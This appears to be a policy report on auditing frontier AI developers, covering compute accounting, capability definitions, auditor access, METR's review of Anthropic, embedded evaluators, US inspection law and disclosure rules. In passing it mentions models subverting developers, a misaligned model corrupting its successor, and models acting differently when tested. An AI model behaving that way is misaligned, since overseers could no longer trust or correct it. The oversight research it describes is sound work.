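Neither calculation will find a model the developer has not mentioned. To prove it has trained nothing above a threshold, a developer would have to account for everything its chips did and show that the work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains. Researchers call this compute accounting.

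In one version, which Baker and colleagues describe, the auditor counts the hours that chips were running and works out how many of them the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The auditor assumes high utilisation so that a company cannot hide a second project behind a claim of inefficiency. This can make an honest company look guilty. In the 60-day example, the chips ran for 72 million chip-hours. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for only about 57 million of them. The remaining 15 million would be enough for a secret run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, but there was no such run, because the chips were working at only 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by assuming a utilisation that companies can reach in practice, and by helping them reach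 it.

### Dean and Larsen's scheme

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose accounts of everything a company does with its chips. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow AI development by moving compute from research to serving customers and safety work. An audit body could use the accounts without sharing that aim.

The company first logs every job. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that the job started. For customer requests, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used for training. It also includes a transcript unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

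The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as the H100-hour. Epoch AI makes this conversion by comparing the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 1,000 of them running for ten hours would count as about 23,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI warns that the method is approximate and works best for training, because other work may depend more on a chip's memory than on its speed. A company that trains on one kind of chip and serves customers on another could make its research share look smaller by choosing a favorable conversion ratio, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the ratios it uses.

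Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or newly installed.

The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its methods, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. It picks these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing this information first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial filings, where a false statement would bring heavier penalties.

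Their example uses a hypothetical company and shows the shares before and after a deliberate slowdown. The shares after the slowdown appear in the version on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
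| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company says and confirming that there is no other compute. The random sample of projects helps with the first task. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of its supposedly harmless research, measured by compute, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and sampling the log cannot reveal projects that are missing from it.

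Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, and that a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. That figure is a reasoned estimate, unsupported by measurements from a working system. On the blog, they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

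With an error of 6%, an auditor could still tell whether a company had cut its research share from 66% to 20%, but the error would be far too large to rule out a secret training run. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, the auditor could miss 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 60 days, more than the threshold in the three state laws.

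### What counts as capabilities work

The published shares mean little unless companies classify their work the same way. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using AI internally for any of these. They admit that many cases are borderline.

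In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to evade it, and that lets reasonable experts agree on most classifications. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both aims, but they exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety, and they value public access to models because it spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would drop either exemption if it proved too hard to apply. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, but they would not argue over activities that use very little compute.

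Much ordinary work is hard to classify. A company might filter dangerous biology papers out of its training data to make a model safer, but Dean and Larsen's list treats data filtering as capabilities work. Engineers who make a model cheaper to run for customers also make it cheaper for the company's own research agents. Staff can turn a test of hacking ability into a training task, and a tool for finding out why a model deceives people may also show why it fails at mathematics. An auditor who followed Westover and Sheffield would count all of this as capabilities work when in doubt.

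That rule is sensible for enforcing a cap on research, because every exemption is a way around the cap. But it will make a company that does a lot of dual-purpose safety research look more reckless than one that does none. An audit body that only wants to inform the public could avoid this problem by publishing mixed work as a separate share, which readers could add to either side.

### Evidence from outside the company's logs

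An auditor who relies on a company's own logs needs another way to learn how many chips the company has. Sales records are a starting point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips from chip sales, company disclosures and the work of outside analysts. But many frontier developers rent their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

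Auditing is easier when a developer rents its computing power, because the auditor can compare the developer's logs with the cloud company's own contracts, invoices and usage records. The auditor should get these records directly from the cloud company and check them against payments in the developer's accounts, because some cloud companies own shares in the developers they supply.

It is also unclear whose compute is being used when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer earns money from this compute but may be unable to switch it to research. Anthropic pays for such capacity and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked only 20%. Counting this compute as the developer's can greatly change the published shares. Suppose a developer uses 200,000 chips for research and 100,000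 to serve customers directly, while a partner serves its model on another 100,000. Research takes 67% of the developer's compute if the partner's chips are excluded and 50% if they are included.

Electricity is harder to hide than a line in a log. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them working hard need about 35 megawatts before cooling. If a company reports that a building full of chips was idle and the meter shows full power for a month, the report is wrong. Baker and colleagues go further and describe how to estimate the number of operations from power use:

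operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second term is difficult because it changes with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving through memory, the cooling and the age of the chip. A few ordinary meters can measure the electricity use of a whole data centre, but the total includes fans, networks and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately would be more accurate but might require redesigning the servers.

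Power use can also hint at what the chips were doing, since training and serving customers produce different patterns of power use over time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) found that changes in timing and memory delays on the chips themselves also revealed patterns of use. An auditor can use such signals to decide where to look, but they are weak proof if a company tries to disguise one kind of work as another.

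The main ways to misreport computing use are to leave out rented capacity, label research as something else and fail to log jobs. Invoices and payments are the best evidence of rented capacity, and they should include payments for other companies' models, which a developer could use for research without running its own chips. Unlogged jobs should create a gap between the work recorded and the electricity used. Neither check detects relabelled research, because the company reports its chips, bills and power use accurately. To find it, an auditor has to read the code or talk to the people who wrote it.

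Employees may be the best safeguard against all three. Baker and colleagues list the people who would probably know about a large undeclared project at a known data centre, including researchers, managers and the staff who run the building. SB 53's special whistleblower protection would cover few of them. Extending it to anyone who reports false accounting of compute would cost little and require no new technology.

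### How nuclear inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar problem for decades in checking that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each country keeps accounts of its material, and the agency verifies them. *Fissile Material Detection using Neutron Coincidence Counters* (Ritter, 2021) quotes the standard agreement, which aims to deter diversion through the "risk of early detection".

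The agency's standards rest on two numbers, the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). A timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium, which a country could soon turn into a weapon, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

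Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20, ships 30 and ends with 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Scales are imperfect and material sticks to pipes, so the shortfall alone does not prove theft. Inspectors ask whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

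The job is simpler at reactors. Inspectors mostly count fuel assemblies, each of which contains a known amount of material, and use cameras and seals to check whether anyone has moved them between visits, as *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) describes. An auditor could count chips similarly, using serial numbers and seals on server racks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimated that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

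A regulator could also borrow the two standards by setting a significant quantity of compute, say 10^25 operations, and basing the frequency of checks on how long a company would need to perform that many in secret. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 hidden H100s would take about 58 days and 50,000 would take about six. Reports every two weeks would be frequent enough to catch the 5,000-chip project before it finished, but not the 50,000-chip one.

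The closest equivalent to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards is the number of chip-hours left after the auditor subtracts declared work and idle time. As with plutonium, the auditor needs to know how large a gap can arise without deception. The IAEA can judge this from decades of measurements. For AI data centres, the size of the gap can depend heavily on one assumption about utilisation, as the 15 million chip-hours in the earlier example show.

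Compute also differs from plutonium in ways that make the auditor's job harder. An auditor can still weigh plutonium that someone forgot to record last year, but a chip-hour is gone once used. If nobody logged the job, the auditor may find only an electricity reading. Unlike a plutonium thief, a company can divert chips without moving them, by running a different program, so an intact seal on the rack doesn't show what the chips ran. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the significant quantity of compute as algorithms improve.

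Compute accounting requires auditors to judge the purpose of each job, so the definition of capabilities work could cause more disputes than the counting. When the IAEA accounts for plutonium, it measures the element and the amount and does not have to decide what the material is for.

### What is ready to use

Experts disagree about how close compute accounting is to working. A United Nations brief (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think cheats could probably get around chip features and external monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. They add that many of the devices do not exist yet, including taps to copy the data passing between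 chips and tamper-proof sensors to record the chips' power use.

Part of the disagreement is about who might be cheating. Baker and colleagues want methods that would work against a hostile government with its own spies and chip engineers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, assumes the same kind of opponent but argues that totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and serving customers, reveal too little, so it would require tamper-resistant evidence about individual jobs. A national audit body faces an easier opponent, because it can question a company's staff under oath, demand records from the company's suppliers and fine the company for lying. It could start with ordinary records and add special hardware later.

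Auditors can already do the two calculations for a single run, if they can see the records, and can compare a developer's chip count with cloud invoices. The industry normally bills by the chip-hour, so companies already record many of them. Anthropic has published some compute shares, but Dean and Larsen's full scheme is still a proposal. Rerunning samples of past work is further along than that scheme but less ready than the calculations. The method is simple in principle, but the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues list fixes, such as saving the random numbers the company used and rerunning whole batches of requests together.

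A legislature that isn't ready to require company-wide accounts could still require the logs. A later audit can correct a poor conversion ratio or reclassify a project only if the company recorded the work at the time. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from customers' requests would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, though privacy agreements would limit how long a company could keep some of the data.

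## Gaining access and testing a developer's claims

Logs of computing power can show that a training run took place, but most of a developer's safety claims are about how a model behaves and how well staff control it. To check those claims, an auditor needs access to the model, its training records and the people who work with it. Deeper access lets the auditor test more claims but also puts more of the company's secrets at risk.

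### What each kind of access can test

| Access | Claims the auditor can test | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The product refuses dangerous requests | Almost nothing, since any customer can see the same |
| Version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability, whether or not it would refuse to use it | Dangerous answers and a tool for producing more |
| Internal reasoning | The model's written reasoning matches its actions, and a monitor would notice a plan to deceive | Worked solutions that a competitor could use as training data |
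| Weights | Safety training survives deliberate tampering | The whole model, if someone copies it |
| Training records | Filters removed dangerous papers, and scoring programs did not reward cheating | Data sources and training methods |
| Staff interviews | The people who approved a release had seen the test results | Plans, internal disputes and the names of critics |
| Internal deployments | Monitors cover every agent, and agents have behaved well in ordinary work | Unreleased models and gaps in the company's security |

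In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued early on that product access is not enough. A tester with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the answers. If a hundred attempts to get a forbidden answer fail, the tester cannot tell whether the model is safe or the prompts were poor. With access to the model's weights, a tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a forbidden answer, and keep making the most effective changes. The tester can also briefly retrain the model to see whether an ability suppressed by safety training comes back.

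An attack that needs the model's weights shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, though it does not prove that a customer could do the same. A model that withstands such an attack has passed a much harder test than one that withstands a hundred guesses at a working attack.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code and the company's own test results. Brundage and colleagues later proposed adding governance records, staff interviews and information on how the company allocates computing power. The depth of access would depend on the audit's scope and how much certainty it needs to provide.

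Auditors can check many claims with only modest access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts a company's information into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and descriptions of controls), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results). Technical information gives the strongest assurance but carries the greatest security risk, so an auditor should ask for the least sensitive record that could settle the claim. For example, dated minutes can show whether a safety committee saw the test results before a release, without the auditor needing access to the model's weights.

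### How much an auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover risks from deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This scope is much wider than that of the three state laws, which address only catastrophes. The auditor would examine the company's digital systems, hardware and governance together, because a rigorous test of one part can give a false picture of the whole, as when a model passes every test but is easy to steal.

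The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how far the auditor depends on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | That the company's information is accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | The smaller number of company statements that the auditor could not confirm |
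| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company has not carried out a serious deception |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with methods that can rule out any deception large enough to matter | The auditor's own skill and honesty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so developers could adopt it immediately. They argue that the leading developers should soon move up to AAL-2, which relies less on the company's word. The upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One obstacle is compute accounting, because an auditor cannot rule out serious deception while a company might still be hiding a large training run.

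The levels describe the evidence behind an audit, not whether the model is safe. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. An audit body should therefore publish the level alongside the finding, so that a company cannot advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a good mark.

### An audit from start to finish

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models. In one section, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section. The review was much narrower than an audit of the whole company, but it shows most of the steps of an audit and where each can go wrong.

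An auditor first settles which claims to test and by what criteria. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies five main claims. For each, METR asked whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with the claim. The central claim was that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic tested this claim by asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

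The wording of a claim determines what could disprove it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would refute it. Another is that "strong" evaluations do not provoke subversion. Apollo and OpenAI could disagree about what "strong" means, so they should define the term before anyone sees the results.

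The auditor then secures the records before anyone can lose or alter them. For a model, this includes recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file. The hash changes if anyone alters even one weight, so an auditor can compare hashes to confirm that the company tested the model it is selling. Companies often compress a model before serving it to customers, which also changes the hash, so the auditor needs a record of each conversion.

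METR began its review on March 6 with a confidential supplement from Anthropic. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report and replies to more than two dozen questions. A small METR team could discuss the new documents with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of that report, which let METR see what the public would miss.

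METR had already measured the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and several other Claude models, though not for this review. Outside measurements were especially useful because Claude had mastered most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey shows why an auditor should also interview staff. On the crucial question, the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

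Following up only the worrying answers is a poor method because it can correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. An auditor with a right to interview staff would have spoken in private to all five and to some of the 11 whose first answers were reassuring. METR also objected that the survey told staff Anthropic would use it for "ruling out" a higher danger level. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage.

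An auditor looking for contrary evidence asks how a company's conclusion could be false even if its facts are right. METR noted, for example, that AI could greatly accelerate progress without full automation, by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in fields such as biology. METR told readers that it had not investigated this assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

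METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It also relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. An auditor assessing an unreleased model would not have this evidence from use.

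A pass or fail verdict would have hidden the fact that METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first wrote it and one that allowed for expected corrections, such as the miscounted answer. METR (2026) recommends the first version. Without it, readers might never have learned that the original report overstated the survey result.

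The review is probably close to AAL-1 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, because METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries for much of the key evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions without a general veto.

Finally, the auditor watches for changes that void the conclusion. METR published its review on May 8, nine weeks after starting it. By then Anthropic had developed Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review does not cover. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption fails. They would combine periodic checks of slow-changing matters like governance, automated monitoring of the product, and a new review after each major release or serious incident. A much better set of research tools should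 also have reopened the claim about Opus 4.6, because the survey asked only about modest improvements.

### Why the auditor has to arrive before release

Nine weeks is a long time if staff are already using the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while both are still inside the company. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An audit after release would also come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

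Many of a model's risks depend on surrounding procedures that customers never see. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an auditor should examine records of the models' ordinary work as well as their test scores.

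### Evaluators inside the company

These arguments have led developers to try embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outsiders continuing, "employee-like" access. The team is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

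Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

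On October 15, Anthropic said that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This removes the main weakness in the terms of METR's review of the Risk Report. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and it used that power heavily on METR's October assessment of AI research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

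In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

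Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether the gaps matter. Every audit agreement should include this right. Apollo Research, which has six people inside OpenAI for four months, has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

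An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may start to share their assumptions, and may soften a finding to keep a friendship, a contract or a chance of a job. METR's team has been at Anthropic for only seven weeks, so it is too early to know whether this is happening. Some conflicts of interest are already visible. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a stake in customers trusting the models it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

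METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts model access and free use from developers. It could lose that access by annoying them. One protection is to work at several companies, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator who has seen four companies' monitoring systems is less likely to accept a weak one as normal, and depends less on any one company's goodwill.

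A public body could replace half of each embedded team every year, so that newcomers question old habits while the others still know the systems. A colleague who has never worked at the company could also review the team's conclusions. Above all, the company should not be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are both voluntary today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of federal legislation.

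### What US law allows an inspector to compel

A law that forced developers to admit inspectors would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* and *See v. City of Seattle*, both from 1967, the Supreme Court held that inspectors enforcing housing and fire codes generally need a warrant if the occupant refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because inspectors do not have to suspect a violation at that address as long as they follow reasonable standards for choosing which places to inspect.

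The Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) and accepted that a warrant could rest on a general inspection plan with neutral criteria. An AI audit body could publish such a plan, for example to inspect every covered developer once a year and again before each major release. A judge could then approve an inspection without evidence of wrongdoing. The plan would also make it harder for officials to single out a company they disliked.

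Inspectors can sometimes enter a "closely regulated" business without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had only ever put four industries in this category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

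The risks of frontier AI make a stronger case for warrantless inspection than those of hotels, but its history of regulation makes a much weaker one, since the first state law took effect only in 2026. A legislature should therefore not assume that courts would allow surprise inspections without a warrant. *Camara* did not rule out prompt warrantless inspections in emergencies, when delay would be dangerous.

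An agency can demand documents more easily. Courts generally enforce an administrative subpoena if the subject is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably specific and the material is relevant. Under *Patel*, the company must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The main drawback is delay, because the company could spend weeks in court while its agents kept working and old logs expired. The law should therefore require the company to preserve all relevant logs and checkpoints as soon as it receives a demand.

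Using private auditors may not avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. An auditor who searches a developer's systems because a statute requires it could count as a government agent.

Gaining access is much less of a problem when the developer consents to an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into government procurement, especially in health and defence. Developers that wanted those contracts would agree to inspection in advance, but others could still refuse.

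### Protecting the weights

A developer will resist any access, voluntary or not, that could let a competitor or foreign spy obtain its model. The safest rule is to let auditors use the weights without holding a copy. They would work on the company's machines, send instructions through an interface and take away only results. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that auditors could run deep tests remotely through such an interface or on the company's premises.

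A limit on outgoing data helps protect a model from theft even if an auditor is dishonest or a hacker takes over their account. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte. If the audit environment lets out no more than a gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take about 1,000 days. Auditors could still export their test results and notes, which are far smaller.

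A data limit does little to protect a training method that an auditor can remember. To protect such methods, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the material on site to part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it so that nobody on the team sees the original. Using the company's own model for the summary would be risky, so the auditor should choose the model and compare a sample of its summaries with the originals.

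Evaluators also need internal rules. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge a finding. A public audit body could solve that by clearing a second reviewer for every project.

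### Protecting the people who talk

Employees can direct an auditor to a log or message that the auditor would not have known to request, but they will do so only if it is safe. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before talking substantively, according to NPR. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other people. But an engineer who wants to report a manager for hiding a test result is unlikely to start a conversation that the company will hear about.

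Apollo also cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI reasonably wants some check because one engineer's casual remark may be wrong. The rule is tolerable because Apollo can still follow a tip to a record that proves the point. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

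The special whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only staff who work on critical risks, and it doesn't mention disclosures to outside auditors. For both reasons, it might not protect an engineer who maintains the data centre and tells an embedded evaluator about an unlogged training run.

An audit law should protect any employee or contractor who gives information to the auditor or the public body in good faith, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids it. Federal securities rules already bar companies from using such agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC. The auditor should be able to interview people without managers or company lawyers in the room, and should keep their names out of its report. The protection would not cover disclosures to the press or a competitor, so trade secrets would stay within a group that is already bound to keep them.

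The law also has to make it possible to prove retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a worker only has to show that reporting fraud contributed to a dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the worker does not have to prove a retaliatory motive. The same rule would suit AI companies, where a manager can easily attribute a dismissal to a reorganisation.

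## Deciding what the public is told

An auditor who has read a developer's logs and interviewed its staff will learn things that would be dangerous or unfair to publish. Before the first audit begins, the audit body should therefore decide who will be told what. The public needs to know whether a model has become dangerous and whether anyone is dealing with it. The regulator, meaning the audit body and the officials who act on its findings, needs enough detail to order a fix and defend the order in court. A few specialists with security clearance, such as government biologists, need the material that would be dangerous in almost anyone else's hands.

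| Information | Public | Regulator | Cleared specialists | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has crossed a threshold | The fact, the date and the name of the threshold | The full finding | Dangerous evidence behind it | People cannot ask whether a developer has met a duty if they do not know it has begun |
| Test scores | The score, its range and the trigger value | Every run, including discarded ones | Results on individual dangerous tasks | A total gives no recipe, but task results can |
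| Test methods | The type and number of tasks, and a harmless sample | The full procedure | Dangerous questions and answers | Developers could train a model on published questions |
| Computing power | A broad range, and shares by purpose | Exact figures and logs | Nothing extra in most cases | Exact figures help rivals work out training methods |
| Safeguards | Their purpose and how often they failed | Designs and full results | Attacks that still work | A working attack is a tool |
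| Incidents | A summary once the flaw is fixed, or after 90 days | A prompt report, as the law requires | Technical details for defenders | Early details could invite copies |
| Internal use | Whether staff use a model above a threshold, and for what kind of work | Permissions and monitoring records | Gaps in the monitoring | Customers never see these models |
| Audit opinion | The opinion, its assurance level and what the auditor could not see | The full report | A classified annex | Readers need to know how far to trust it |

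The 90-day limit comes from software security, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after about three months, even if the maker has not fixed it. Without a deadline, a developer could keep an incident secret by never finishing the repair.

Deciding what to publish is harder for trade secrets than for dangerous material. Anthropic considers compute and training information, for example, commercially sensitive. A rival that knew a model's exact training compute and its test scores could estimate how efficient the company's methods were. Publishing a range, such as "10^25 to 10^26 operations", would reveal much less while still letting readers know roughly how large the project was.

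### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best test so far of what an evaluator can publish after deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

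One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

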